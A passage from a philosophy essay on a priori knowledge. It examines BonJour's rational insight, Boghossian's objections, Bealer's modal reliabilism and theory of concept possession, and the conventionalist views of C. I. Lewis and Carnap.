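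The problem remains even if the insight is about the Argerich inference alone. According to Boghossian, the person making the inference would still have to reason that anyone who has justified premises and knows an inference to be valid may draw its conclusion, that he meets these conditions, and that he may therefore draw this conclusion. The conditional about wet streets raises the same problem, because accepting it gives the woman another premise and she still has to infer that it rained.

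Wright has suggested a solution, though he does not endorse it. Recognising that an inference is valid might justify the conclusion directly, without serving as a premise, much as seeing the sky justifies the belief that it is blue. Boghossian thinks the two cases are too different. When we say we can see that it is going to rain, we actually see dark clouds and infer the rain. Similarly, he thinks there is too large a gap between seeing that (1) and (2) guarantee (3) and believing "I am justified in believing (3)".

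This answer isn't convincing, because the man with the schedule concludes that Argerich is playing and need not form any belief about his own justification. The gap between seeing that his premises guarantee that she is playing and believing that she is playing is much smaller. So BonJour can adopt Wright's solution. But he cannot also require people to judge that each step is legitimate before they take it, since acting on that judgement would be another step.

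Boghossian concludes that some basic inferences must be "blind" but blameless. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote of following a rule, "I obey the rule blindly." A child who is told that there is no school if it snows, and then sees snow, seems entitled to conclude that there is no school without having thought about validity. BonJour could reply that she sees the connection even though she has no word for it. But it's hard to distinguish seeing the connection from simply being good at drawing such conclusions.

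But BonJour was looking for more than blamelessness. Someone might blamelessly follow a bad rule that everyone around her accepts, and Boghossian leaves open whether a rule must be valid to transmit justification. Christopher Peacocke, whose book is reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Realm of Reason*, makes a stronger demand. He holds that a person is entitled to a step in reasoning partly because steps of that kind tend to lead to true judgements. So blind reasoning is a good reason to reject the claim that we must see every conclusion follow, but it does not yet explain why our basic rules are good.

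### What an act of insight consists in

Boghossian's best-known complaint is that nobody has explained "in what an act of rational insight could intelligibly consist". He accepts that we can think about properties and reason our way to conclusions about them, but he doubts that we can discern their natures without any reasoning. He wrote in 2001 that a theory of insight should show how some capacity of ours works on the properties we think about to reveal what they are like; otherwise "rational insight" is only a label for the ability we wanted to explain.

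BonJour answers that some insights must be irreducible. If we explained every insight as a series of simpler steps, we would need further insights to see that those steps were correct, and this would lead to a regress. He finds nothing in our mental life more intelligible than these irreducible insights. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to turn every insight into a chain of reasoning, but Boghossian could be satisfied by a different kind of explanation. For example, scientists can explain how we see a tomato by describing light, eyes and brains, and we don't have to see that each stage is correct in order to see the tomato.

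BonJour also compares insight with consciousness. Nobody has a satisfactory account of consciousness, but it would be absurd to deny that it exists. He concedes that the existence of insight is less obvious, and says that this is why he needed the argument from scepticism. Morlock accepts that the comparison has some force, but doubts that the argument from scepticism can make up for this difference. Its plausibility depends on examples of beliefs that already look a priori, yet BonJour wanted it to support his appeal to examples.

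She adds that the comparison creates a problem for some rationalists. Psychologists and neuroscientists study consciousness, so they should be able to tell us something about insight too. But Bealer, for example, holds that philosophers can in principle answer most of their central questions without relying substantively on the sciences. A rationalist might say that we need science to learn how insight works but not to know that we have it. Morlock replies that philosophers cannot find out how widely people share their insights without empirical research.

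BonJour also uses insight to explain how we know that red and green exclude each other, whereas we usually mention consciousness as something that needs explaining. Something we don't understand can still exist, but it doesn't do much to explain anything else.

Boghossian has since changed his mind about intuitions. In *Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori* (2020), he argues that we cannot account for all a priori justification without them and that they are less obscure than he used to think. But he postpones explaining how they justify beliefs, so his question to BonJour is still open, even though he no longer treats it as a reason to reject intuitions.

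### How a property could be in the mind

When someone sees a tomato, the tomato causes her experience. The property of redness is not an object in space and does not seem to cause anything. Paul Benacerraf and Hartry Field's challenge to knowledge of abstract things rests partly on this point. In *Intuitions and the Understanding*, Boghossian (2016) agrees that we have no causal connection to abstract reality, although he had come to defend intuitions by then.

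BonJour therefore plays down the comparison with eyesight. In his view, a thought is about triangles because of its intrinsic character, not because triangles caused it. He revives the Aristotelian idea that a thought about triangularity *instantiates* that property, meaning that the thought has the property, as a ripe tomato has redness. If so, we can examine triangularity by examining the thought.

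Boghossian objects that the thought would then be triangular, which is absurd. Medieval followers of Aristotle said that a form exists differently in the mind than in things, but it is hard to say what the difference is. In another version of the view, the thought instantiates a more complex universal (a property that many things can share) that *contains* triangularity. This need not make the thought triangular. Similarly, a blueberry isn't red even though it has the property of not being red, which arguably contains redness.

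BonJour and Bealer share the general idea that the mind's link to properties is part of what thinking is, so it requires no causal contact with them. Bealer locates this link in the full possession of concepts.

BonJour suggests that rational insight resembles introspection of what we are thinking. But if a woman who introspects finds only her own concepts, she learns how she classifies colours, as the framework view holds. Her justification would also not count as a priori on the usual definition, which treats introspection as a kind of experience. BonJour can avoid these conclusions only if the colours themselves, and not just her representations of them, are in her thought.

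Even so, having a property in mind does not explain how we learn about it. Boghossian points out that the belief that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees and the belief that they add up to 320 degrees would both contain triangularity, so its presence does not explain why only the first is justified. Likewise, redness and greenness would both be present in the thought that some surface has both colours all over. BonJour could say that anyone who attends carefully to the colours will see that this thought cannot be true, but that is the act of insight he was asked to explain. At best, his account shows how we can think about properties and leaves open how we find out what they exclude.

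### Whether possessing concepts would be enough

A rival proposal is that possessing the relevant concepts is enough to justify basic a priori beliefs. It is appealing because the mind then needs access only to the information in its own concepts. The proposal works well for the claim that all vixens are female. It is less clear that it works for a claim Boghossian discusses, that all quadrilaterals have four interior angles. The usual definition mentions four sides and no angles, so someone who knows it still has to work out that there are four angles. For the red-green claim, nobody has found a suitable definition.

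Someone who thinks concepts explain our a priori beliefs might say that anyone willing to call a surface red and green all over doesn't fully understand "red". This may be true, but it leaves open why a condition for having a concept should be a reason to believe something about colours. Boghossian has tried for years to show that the two are connected in some cases, and he grants that the connection is not trivial. BonJour has a simple explanation: competent speakers reject the combination because they see that the colours exclude each other.

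The independence of colours from language, which BonJour stresses, does not settle the matter in his favour, because his opponents can accept that our concepts don't make colours exclude each other. Boghossian holds that even "All squares are four-sided" is about squares and that facts about squares make it true. A concept theorist can say the same about colours and still hold that we know they exclude each other by understanding our concepts. BonJour needs the further claim that understanding alone cannot supply a reason for belief, and his account of how insight supplies one is incomplete.

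His account also fits some philosophical examples much better than others. In the red-green case, it is at least plausible that we see why the claim is true. In Gettier's case, as Boghossian observes, a reader can see why Smith's belief is true and justified, but it just strikes her that Smith doesn't *know*. She may suspect that he doesn't know because his reasoning includes a false step, or because he could easily have been wrong. Philosophers still disagree about the explanation, and Boghossian thinks the verdict would stand even if every such explanation failed. If a priori justification requires seeing why a claim is true, most readers of Gettier lack it for their verdict. A rationalist who wants to defend that verdict has to explain how an intuition can justify a belief when the person cannot see why the belief is true.

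## Intuition as a basic source of evidence

George Bealer holds that an intuition can justify a belief even if the person cannot see why the belief is true. On his view, if a reader of Gettier has the intuition that Smith's belief isn't knowledge, she has evidence that it isn't, even if she can't explain why. He thinks intuition is evidence because it is necessarily connected to truth, at least in people who think well enough.

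Bealer argues in three stages that intuition is a basic source of evidence. He first tries to show that philosophers who refuse to count intuitions as evidence cannot justify their own position. He then asks what connection with truth makes something a basic source, one that counts as evidence without support from another source. Finally, he derives that connection from what it takes to understand a concept.

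### Empiricism judged by its own standard

The opponents in the first stage are followers of Quine. According to Bealer, they accept three principles:

1. *Empiricism.* A person's evidence consists of her experiences and observations.
2. *Holism.* To find out which theories are justified for a person, we look for the simplest overall theory that accounts for all or most of her evidence. That theory and its parts are justified for her, and nothing else is.
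3. *Naturalism.* When the evidence is a person's experiences and observations, this simplest overall theory consists of the natural sciences, with the logic and mathematics they need.

Together these imply that a theory is justified for a person if and only if it belongs to the natural sciences or to the logic and mathematics those sciences need. Quineans have in mind the sciences in their simplest regimented form, rewritten in a spare logical notation with as few basic terms as possible. A physicist could state her laws in this notation without saying that something is necessary or that two words mean the same. Quineans conclude that no claim about necessity, definition or synonymy is justified.

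Bealer applies the same test to the principles themselves. They contain the words "justified", "evidence", "explain", "theory" and "simplest", none of which is a basic term of regimented science. Defining these words in scientific terms could bring the principles into science, but Quineans cannot do this, because defining a word means claiming that two expressions have the same meaning or that two properties are identical, and Quineans have given up all such claims. So the principles do not belong to the sciences, and by their own standard nobody is justified in accepting them.

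This shows that nobody can accept all three principles and consistently think she is justified in doing so. It does not show that any of them is false, since an unjustified claim can be true. Bealer finds holism and naturalism plausible, so he replaces the first principle with one that counts both experiences and intuitions as basic evidence. Intuitions about what is a good explanation or what counts as evidence can then support the principles.

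The argument depends on the claim that Quineans cannot define "justified". Quine allowed people to introduce a new symbol as an abbreviation for a longer expression. Bealer replies that such a stipulation cannot define "evidence" or "justified", because these words are already in use and already have meanings. A Quinean could disregard what they mean and replace "justified" with a psychological term for beliefs formed in certain ways. But then her claim that intuitions justify nothing would no longer contradict the claim that they do justify beliefs in the ordinary sense.

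Albert Casullo makes a simpler reply in *Intuition, Thought Experiments, and the A Priori*. An empiricist can hold that all evidence comes from experience without sharing Quine's distrust of meaning and necessity. She can let the sciences determine whether there are facts about meaning, and linguists do seem to investigate when two expressions are synonymous. Casullo reports that empiricists today widely reject the Quinean premise on such grounds. Bealer's argument therefore works only against the combination of views he designed it for.

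### Arguments against other empiricists

Another of Bealer's arguments does not depend on Quine. He argues that empiricists must decide what counts as an observation or an explanation, and that they do so by consulting their intuitions about examples, which are a source of evidence they officially reject.

Casullo answers that empiricists object only to evidence that does not come from experience. Bealer distinguishes rational intuitions from physical ones by whether they seem necessary, but how an intuition seems does not reveal what produced it. Years of dealing with people who know things may have produced the impression that Smith *must* lack knowledge. In that case, an empiricist can use the intuition without inconsistency. Casullo thinks only empirical research could show whether experience plays this role, and he also demands such support from empiricists who assume that it does.

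The other argument is an analogy. In *On the Possibility of Philosophical Knowledge*, Bealer (1996) imagines "visualists", who accept only visual experience as evidence and ignore touch, hearing and smell. This would be arbitrary, and he asks why it is any less arbitrary to leave out intuition. An empiricist might say that we may drop a source if the best theory built on our other sources doesn't imply that it is reliable. People could properly use this test to reject a political authority whose pronouncements they had always trusted, but visualists could not properly use it to reject touch. Bealer's explanation is that the authority is intuitively less basic than experience, while touch is intuitively as basic as sight. Intuition also seems to him as basic as experience, so he concludes that empiricists cannot use the test against it.

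Casullo changes the example so that the authority's followers have the intuition that its word is as basic as experience. By Bealer's rule, they could never use the test against the authority, but people without that intuition could, and neither group would have a way to persuade the other. Similarly, an empiricist who lacks Bealer's intuition about how basic intuition is may use the test against intuition. Casullo calls this the Stalemate Problem and concludes that rationalists can defend their standards no better than empiricists can.

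This is a convincing reply to Bealer. It gives someone who shares his intuition no reason to abandon it, but she still has to explain why intuitions are evidence. Casullo also points out that the failure of one account of our knowledge would not show that a rival account succeeds.

### Why reliable guessing is not evidence

An obvious explanation of why intuitions are evidence is that they are usually true. Bealer thinks the right explanation must be of this general kind because, as he argues in other work, explanations based on convention, coherence or usefulness would force us to count as evidence things that clearly are not.

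Bealer thinks only basic sources of evidence must be reliable, and that there are two of these, intuition and phenomenal experience, which is how things appear to a person. Other sources, such as testimony, can provide evidence even when they are unreliable. A woman whose neighbours all lie to her, and who could never detect it, still has reason to believe what they tell her. Bealer says their testimony gives her evidence because the best overall theory based on her basic sources would judge it reliable, even though that judgement would be wrong.

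A source can be reliable by a law of nature and still not be a basic source of evidence. Bealer describes a creature that guesses whether certain extremely difficult mathematical claims are true. On a distant planet, much more intelligent beings have proved these claims, and they use telepathy to make the creature guess correctly. By a law of nature, this always works. The creature does not know that these beings exist, and nobody on its own planet could ever prove the claims. It just guesses, like people with blindsight, who can guess correctly about objects they are not aware of seeing. If it guesses that Fermat's Last Theorem is true, the guess gives it no reason to believe the theorem.

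BonJour would say that the creature, like the clairvoyant Norman, has no reason from its own point of view to trust its guesses. Bealer's objection is instead that the creature is only contingently reliable. An equally attentive creature with nobody helping it could guess in the same way and be mostly wrong. He adds that it would make no difference if the species had evolved this power because true guesses helped it survive.

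Bealer has another reason for thinking that the reliability of intuition cannot be contingent. If it were, there could be creatures whose intuitions about what is possible differed systematically from ours and were mostly false. He argues that the difference could leave their practical reasoning unaffected, so they would survive as well as our ancestors did. Natural selection could not then explain why we have true intuitions rather than theirs. A sceptic might accept this and conclude that we have no reason to think our own intuitions about possibility are true. To answer this, Bealer needs to show that such creatures are impossible, and on his theory of concepts they would not fully understand what possibility is.

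### The necessary connection with truth

Bealer looks for the weakest necessary connection with truth that intuition and experience have and other sources lack. He cannot require intuitions always to be true, since naive comprehension is intuitive but false. He could require them to be true for anyone in ideal cognitive conditions, but he finds that a weaker requirement is enough. According to his view, *modal reliabilism*, a candidate source is basic if and only if, for cognitive conditions of some suitably high quality, necessarily, if someone in those conditions built a theory from the source's deliverances, the theory would correctly classify most of them as true or false.

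Cognitive conditions include intelligence, attention and memory. Suppose a mathematician collects her intuitions about sets, discovers that naive comprehension leads to a contradiction, and develops a theory that rejects it but keeps most of her other intuitions. Using this theory, she correctly judges that naive comprehension is false, although it had seemed true to her. The definition requires most judgments made in this way to be correct in every possible case in which someone thinks well enough. Telepathic guesses don't meet this requirement, because a creature can think well when no one is helping it guess.

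Without a further restriction, the definition would count too many mental states as sources of evidence. The belief that there is no largest prime number is necessarily true, but if a hypnotist gave someone that belief, it would not be evidence. Bealer excludes this case by requiring a source to be a natural type of mental state, such as intuition, belief or guessing. Believing one particular theorem doesn't qualify because it is an artificially restricted case of belief. On his account, intuition must therefore be a natural type to count as a source.

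Ernest Sosa raised a difficulty for this view in *Rational intuition* (1996). As *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy* reports, he considered reducing every seeming, sensory or intellectual, to an unprompted inclination to believe. If so, intuition would be one such inclination among others, and the inclinations that wishes and prejudices produce have no necessary connection with truth.

Bealer replies with a drawing that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. Someone told to look for the duck sees a duck. She may still be disposed to believe that it is a rabbit when nobody prompts her, so she has the disposition without the seeming. Sosa's defenders could add that a seeming requires introspective awareness of the disposition, but Bealer answers that things can appear a certain way to infants and animals that do not introspect. He also regards introspection as a kind of seeming, so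 the analysis would lead to a regress. His reply works against analyzing seemings as dispositions to believe, but not as the felt inclinations that Earlenbaugh and Molyneux have in mind. Someone who sees the duck presumably feels inclined to believe that it is a duck, as they would expect.

The handout for a Harvard seminar, *A Rationalist Account of Intuitions (Pt. 2)* (2007), questions the part of the definition about building a theory. If any theory counts, a good thinker could build a bad one that got most of the assessments wrong. If only the best theory counts, the definition already relies on the reasoning and intuition that people need to find that theory. Bealer could accept this, because we also need to reason when we use experience as evidence. But then someone who doubted intuition could not use the definition to check whether intuition is a basic source.

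### The woman who says "multigon"

Even if intuition has a necessary connection with truth, we still need to know why. Bealer's answer depends on a distinction between two ways of having a concept. A person has a concept *nominally* if she has beliefs, desires or similar attitudes that involve it, even if her understanding of it contains mistakes or gaps. For example, a man who believes he has arthritis in his thigh has the concept of arthritis nominally, but he misunderstands it, since arthritis affects only joints. Someone can also have beliefs about contracts without knowing whether they have to be in writing. A person has a concept *determinately* if she has it without such mistakes or gaps.

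To find out what this involves, Bealer imagines a woman who starts using a new word, "multigon", in her journal without defining it. She applies it to pentagons, octagons and other many-sided figures, but has never considered whether triangles or rectangles are multigons. Suppose that she has a definite concept and has it determinately, and that a multigon is either any closed, straight-sided plane figure or only one with at least five sides.

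One day she asks herself whether a triangle could be a multigon. She is intelligent and attentive, and understands the question. Bealer thinks it will seem to her that a triangle could be a multigon if the first property is the right one, and that it couldn't if the second is. If she had the wrong intuition, or none, we should say that she did not have the concept determinately after all, or that something was wrong with her thinking.

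Bealer thinks a person may have a concept determinately before she can have the relevant intuition. In one of his examples, a woman uses "chromic" for the shades of colour she experiences, but not for black or white. She has never experienced grey, so she cannot even ask whether it is chromic. She may still have the concept determinately, provided that she would have the right intuition if she came to experience grey. In one version, a law of nature ensures that any attempt to give her this experience would kill her. Then it is enough that she, or someone in a situation just like hers, could have had the experience and the intuition without this law.

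### A priori stability

Bealer now tries to define determinate understanding in general. Part of his definition concerns property-identities, which are claims of the form "to be F is to be A", such as "to be a multigon is to be a closed, straight-sided plane figure". He could say that a person understands such a claim determinately if she would have intuitions that imply it when it is true. But there are well-known problems with definitions that rely on what someone *would* do, so he introduces a notion he calls *a priori stability*. A person settles with a priori stability that p is true if and only if, for some level of cognitive conditions and some stock of concepts:

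1. at that level and with those concepts, she looks for intuitions that bear on p and builds a theory from them, and the theory affirms p; and
2. necessarily, if her cognitive conditions were at least as good and her stock of concepts included at least those concepts, any theory she built in this way would also affirm p.

She must understand p in the same way throughout.

The second condition is needed because a first answer may not last. Someone who has just started thinking about sets may build a theory that affirms naive comprehension, but a better thinker would notice the contradiction and change the theory. So the beginner has not settled the matter with a priori stability. The woman with the journal has settled her question about triangles with a priori stability if neither greater intelligence nor a new concept could change her answer.

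Determinate understanding then has two properties:

- *Correctness:* if it is possible for a person who understands p in this way to settle with a priori stability that p is true, then p is true.
- *Completeness:* if p is true, it is possible for such a person to settle with a priori stability that it is.

Correctness concerns the quality of a person's possible intuitions, and completeness concerns whether she could have enough of them. These intuitions need not be about trivial claims. Bealer's examples include the claim that to be an equilateral triangle is to be an equiangular one. People can prove this only by using axioms of geometry that he counts as synthetic.

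### Making room for water

Completeness in this form conflicts with the view that water is necessarily H2O. Completeness implies that if being water is being H2O, anyone with a determinate understanding of that claim could settle it by reflection, but chemists had to discover it empirically.

Bealer therefore weakens the requirement. Imagine a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its lakes has a different composition, XYZ. Someone who understands "water" should have the intuition that if all the water here is H2O, the liquid there is not water. She should also be able to see that the people there could truly say "water is XYZ", using "water" for their own liquid. So she needs to be able to settle only that the claim "water is H2O" has some true *counterpart*, not that the claim itself is true. A counterpart is a claim that plays the same role for a community whose situation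 seems from the inside exactly like ours.

The first two conditions are too weak, because people could meet them with concepts they barely grasp. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam said he could not tell a beech from an elm, yet he could still have the right intuitions about what sort of thing a kind of tree is. Bealer says that Putnam's understanding of "beech" would change if he learned enough truths about beeches, whereas someone who already understands the word determinately can keep learning without such a change. He therefore adds a third condition, that a person's understanding of the word must stay the same whichever truths she comes to believe.

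Weakening the completeness condition makes no difference for many philosophical claims. Bealer calls a word *semantically stable* if it would mean the same in every community whose situation is exactly like ours from the inside. "Pain" is stable because people in such a community would use it for the same feeling, while "water" is unstable, as the story of the other planet shows. A claim in stable terms has only itself as a counterpart, so the original condition applies to it. Bealer hypothesizes that most central terms of philosophy, including "know", "evidence" and "good", are stable.

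The application to Gettier depends on this hypothesis. Hilary Kornblith, whose view Casullo discusses, thinks obvious instances of a kind trigger our intuitions about it, and our existing knowledge of the world shapes those intuitions. If knowledge is a kind whose nature we have to discover, as we did with water, intuitions about Smith in Gettier's case could start the inquiry but not finish it. Bealer relies on further intuitions to classify "know" as stable, but Kornblith need not accept that those intuitions settle the question.

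### Possible thinkers and actual ones

*A Rationalist Account of Intuitions (Pt. 2)* objects that Bealer's theory describes what someone with a determinate understanding of knowledge could work out in good enough conditions, without showing that any of us is such a person. It adds that Bealer bases the theory on his own present intuitions about multigons and guesses. He therefore already needs a determinate understanding of the relevant concepts, at least for the purposes of his argument.

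In *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy*, Bealer takes as a premise that it is at least *possible* to have most of the central concepts of philosophy determinately, and says it would be ad hoc to deny this. He leaves open whether humans will ever be in the conditions he describes, though he thinks we may come close by working together over generations. He also allows that determinate understanding may come in degrees, and says we are already close enough with elementary claims. This is plausible for the claim that if P is true then not-not-P is true, but less so for the claim that zombies are possible. When two philosophers disagree about such a claim, the theory implies that at least one of them has made a mistake, misunderstands a concept or has a different one, but it doesn't help us tell which. Bealer denies that any experiment we could perform would reveal whether intuition has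 the necessary connection with truth.

The theory also treats the telepathic creature oddly. The creature's guesses are always right, but the theory doesn't count them as evidence, because other creatures making such guesses could be wrong. Yet it counts a confused philosopher's intuitions as evidence, because other possible thinkers in better conditions would end up with mostly correct theories. It is hard to see why those thinkers' success should give the philosopher a reason to believe anything if the creature's own success gives it none.

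It is also unclear whether the theory of concepts explains the connection that modal reliabilism requires. The seminar handout expresses doubt that the two connections with truth are the same, and the case of the man with arthritis shows why they might differ, since he could be brilliant and attentive and still misunderstand "arthritis". Bealer accepts that misunderstandings might spoil some of the intuitions of a person in good conditions, but denies that this could be the norm. His definition of determinate understanding does not establish this, because it covers only what follows if someone understands a concept determinately and leaves open how many concepts an intelligent person will understand in that way.

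Sarch (2010), in *Bealer and the autonomy of philosophy*, argues that Bealer's account of concept possession faces serious problems, and that even if it were true, it would not follow that we can answer the central questions of philosophy by reflecting on our intuitions. One apparent gap in Bealer's argument that we can is the step from property-identities to other claims. Whether anyone has free will, for instance, is not a question about whether two properties are the same. Bealer says that a theory good enough to settle all the property-identities would also have to include the axioms needed to prove them, and that these axioms should yield the rest of our a priori knowledge. He presents this as likely but does not prove it.

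The theory also may not make the red-green belief basic. Bealer says that philosophers give the most weight to intuitions about particular cases, and much less to theoretical ones. Casullo points out that if this holds for a priori knowledge in general, nobody has basic knowledge that nothing is red and green all over. We would have to infer it as the best explanation of our intuitions about particular surfaces. That inference would also rely on general principles, which would need their own justification. Casullo doesn't claim that Bealer accepts this result, since Bealer may have meant his remark to apply only to the analysis of concepts.

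### What the account builds in

Bealer defines determinate understanding partly by its connection with truth, so it is unsurprising that the intuitions of people who understand their concepts determinately lead to the truth. The handout compares this to arguing that our moral intuitions are evidence if and only if they are reliable, and reliable if and only if we fully understand what is morally permissible. Anyone who doubts our moral intuitions will doubt that we have this understanding for the same reason.

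Bealer (1998), in *Concept Possession*, defends the definition by asking what else could explain the examples. If someone fully understood the question of whether triangles are multigons but still couldn't answer it, however intelligent she became, her failure would be hard to explain. This argument is persuasive for multigons, but less so for a question like whether zombies are possible, where she might fail because there is no fact that reflection alone can discover. Bealer also says that his explanation of why intuition leads to truth is simpler than Kurt Gödel's, which treats mathematical intuition as a sort of perception without the senses.

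In *A Theory of Concepts and Concept Possession*, Bealer (1998) argues that a theory of understanding can tell us about more than our own minds, because concepts are not mental. In his view, the concept of being a triangle would exist even if nobody ever thought about triangles, and a true claim about what it is to be a triangle is about a property that figures have. So if determinate understanding leads someone to affirm such a claim, she has learned something about figures.

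But the independent existence of concepts does not explain which ones a person has. Before the woman with the journal thinks about triangles, her use of "multigon" fits two properties equally well. Perhaps she has the concept of one and not the other because of how she would respond to triangles. If so, her intuition is sure to be right, since her tendency to have it helps determine which property she is thinking about. A woman with an identical journal and the opposite intuition would also be right, but about a different property. Someone who accepts the framework view could agree with all of this and say the same about two people who disagree about Smith.

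If something else determines which concept she has, it is no longer obvious that her intuition must match that concept. For a word in ordinary use, her concept might depend on other speakers, or on which of the two properties is the more natural category. Bealer constructed the multigon example so that neither would matter. He holds that some underlying feature of her understanding explains both which concept she has and what she would find intuitive. He does not say what that feature is, and it could be a rule for sorting figures that she has adopted without noticing.

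The claim about equilateral triangles is better evidence for his view, because nobody seems to have adopted a rule that their angles must be equal. We can prove that they are, but the proof needs axioms, and C. I. Lewis would say that we also chose the axioms.

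## Conceptual frameworks as the origin of necessary truths

Rationalists think that intuition supports the axioms of geometry. In *A Pragmatic Conception of the A Priori*, C. I. Lewis (1923) instead traces all a priori truth to stipulations, which are decisions about how to classify things. People could have made these decisions differently. If he is right, our sense that something must be so comes from such a decision and is not evidence about the things we classify.

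### Necessary but not forced on us

Lewis thinks we adopt a priori truths freely. They are necessary in the sense of not being contingent, because we have decided to maintain them "no matter what" and will count nothing as an exception. Philosophers often describe necessary truths as ones that the mind cannot help accepting, but Lewis thinks this description fits experience instead. Someone who looks at a ripe tomato in daylight sees red whether she wants to or not.

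In a later book, *Mind and the World Order* (1929), Lewis argued that a priori principles must have alternatives. Wagner, in *C. I. Lewis on the Problem of the A Priori*, reconstructs this as an objection to Kant, who thought the mind imposes one fixed set of forms on experience. If we could not conceive of doing without those forms, we could not tell whether they came from the mind or from the world, and they might just be regularities that have held so far. We can recognise a principle as our own contribution only if we could have acted differently. BonJour never thought the exclusion of red and green was our contribution, so the objection doesn't affect him.

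Lewis's main examples are the laws of logic. The law of excluded middle, by which everything is either white or not white, expresses a decision to sort things into two groups. Lewis says we could instead have sorted them into white things, black things and whatever lies between. The law of contradiction rules out calling anything both white and not white, but it does not determine which other properties exclude whiteness. "To discover what contradicts what we must always consult the character of experience", he writes. That remark makes the incompatibility of red and green look like an empirical discovery. To treat it as a priori, a follower of Lewis has to say that the definitions of the colour words include a rule that gives each point of a surface only one colour.

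Lewis also points out that there are several consistent logics. In Bertrand Russell's logic, "P implies Q" is true unless P is true and Q is false. So if you cut twenty sentences out of a newspaper and draw two from a hat, at least one must imply the other. Few people reason like this, but the system never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. Lewis concludes that convenience is the only reason to prefer one such logic to another.

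The example of three groups is weaker than it looks, because someone who sorts things into white, black and in between can still agree that everything is either white or not white. The last two groups are both not white. To reject the law of excluded middle, she would have to use "not" differently, and then it is unclear whether she is denying anything the rest of us believe.

### Mill's demon

John Stuart Mill thought arithmetic rests on experience. According to Lewis, Mill imagined a demon that adds a fifth thing whenever someone puts two things together with two others, and concluded that two and two would make five in such a world.

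Lewis replies that we would just have to distinguish arithmetic from physics more carefully. Suppose a woman puts two black marbles into an urn with two white ones, then finds three black and two white, one more black marble than she put in. She would conclude that a physical law makes an extra object appear when two pairs are brought together, but she would still say that two and two are four. When a count goes wrong in our own world, we likewise blame a chemical reaction or an optical illusion rather than arithmetic.

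Lewis is right that we wouldn't give up arithmetic, but the marble example does not show why. He thinks it is because we have a policy of explaining away every apparent exception. A rationalist can say that we look for the origin of the extra marble because we see that two and two cannot make five. Lewis would have a better case if he could describe the arithmetic we might have chosen instead, but he doesn't, and he says that the laws of arithmetic would be true "in any possible world".

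### Lightning at two places

Lewis's best example comes from Einstein's popular book on relativity. Lightning strikes a railway track at two places, A and B. To find out whether the strikes were simultaneous, we first have to say what "simultaneous" means. Einstein suggests stationing an observer halfway between A and B, with two mirrors at a right angle so that she can watch both places. The strikes are simultaneous if she sees the two flashes together.

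One might object that this works only if light takes as long to reach her from A as from B. To check that, she would need synchronised clocks at A and B, but to synchronise them, she would already need to know which events at A are simultaneous with which events at B. Einstein answers that the equality of the two travel times is a stipulation he makes of his own free will to give "simultaneous" a definite meaning, not a hypothesis about light.

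Lewis concludes that every science needs such stipulations before it can begin empirical investigation, and that its fundamental laws are a priori because they provide these stipulations. Scientists may still abandon a stipulation. If A turned out to be simultaneous with B, and B with C, but not A with C, physicists would drop Einstein's definition because it was useless, not because they had found it false.

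Before Einstein, it seemed intuitively obvious that two distant events either happen at the same time for every observer or for none. On his definition of simultaneity, an observer beside a railway track can correctly judge that two lightning strikes were simultaneous while an observer on a moving train correctly judges that one came first. So what had seemed necessary was a feature of one way of describing time. Philosophers of physics still dispute how much choice Einstein had in defining simultaneity this way. David Malament proved in 1977 that, under certain conditions, Einstein's relation is the only reasonable one definable from facts about which events could affect which. But the intuition that simultaneity is the same for every observer fails even if Einstein had no real choice.

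### Intuition as awareness of our own intentions

According to Lewis, when we know something a priori, we are aware of "our own fundamental ways of acting and our own intellectual intent". On this account, the woman who finds that nothing can be red and green all over is aware that she would not call any surface both, whatever it looked like. She would call it striped or iridescent, or attribute its appearance to the lighting. This explains why she doesn't need to inspect any surfaces, and why no surface could prove her wrong.

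But people can refuse to give up any belief. Someone might resolve to maintain that her horoscope is always right, and attribute every failure to a misreading. Lewis can reply that she has defined a "correct reading" as one that comes true, so her claim no longer predicts anything. This is a good reply, but it implies that a priori truths are less informative than they seem. Most people who accept the red-green claim think they know something about surfaces, not just about what they are willing to say.

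Another difficulty is that nobody remembers deciding most of these things. Lewis describes our categories as social products, which people have shaped by cooperating over a long time. A person can therefore follow a rule she never chose, and its consequences may surprise her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis* reports his later view that we can overlook what our own concepts commit us to, but can correct the mistake just by thinking.

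According to the entry, this view relies on the unstated principle that if it seems to someone on reflection that one of her concepts includes another, she has some justification for believing that it does. This principle resembles Chudnoff's dogmatism, but covers only beliefs about meaning. So even Lewis seems to need a basic source of evidence. That need is compatible with the framework view, which allows intuitions to be evidence of a person's framework.

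By 1946 Lewis had also stopped treating analytic truth as a matter of convention. He still thought that we choose the criteria for applying "dog" and "animal", but that once we have chosen them, it is not up to us whether the criteria for "dog" include those for "animal". In the same way, a plan to visit Paris includes a plan to visit France, whatever the traveller decides.

This later position is more plausible, because choosing what a sentence means is different from making it true. Järvilehto (2009), in *The Pragmatic A Priori of C.I. Lewis*, uses the example of Pluto. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union added to the definition of "planet" the requirement that a planet has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit, so "Pluto is a planet" became false. But Pluto itself didn't change, and what astronomers meant by the sentence in 2005 is still true. Similarly, a convention can settle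 which properties "red" and "green" stand for, but it doesn't explain why nothing has both properties all over. If the explanation is that one criterion excludes the other without anyone having decided that it should, Lewis's view becomes hard to distinguish from the rationalism he rejected.

### Carnap's linguistic frameworks

Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical positivist, applied a similar idea to questions about what exists. In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950), he describes a linguistic framework as a system of rules for talking about some kind of thing. Once we have adopted the framework of numbers, we can ask *internal* questions, such as whether there is a prime number greater than a hundred, and answer them using its rules. Whether numbers really exist is an *external* question, about the framework as a whole. Carnap imagines two philosophers who disagree about this. He cannot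 think of any evidence that both would regard as relevant, and he concludes that their question is really a practical one about whether to adopt the framework.

Some philosophers believe that we need an "ontological insight" into whether numbers exist before we may adopt the framework of numbers. Carnap denies this, because in adopting it we assert nothing. A framework's efficiency is a reason to use it, but not evidence that the things it refers to exist. For example, physicists describe places with three coordinates. If it were confirmed beyond doubt that a ball had left a sealed box at a séance, four coordinates might be advisable. With a fourth dimension, the ball could get out without passing through the sides, much as you can lift a coin out of a circle drawn on paper without crossing the line. Physicists also use irrational numbers, although every measurement gives a rational one.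 Without them, the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 would have no length.

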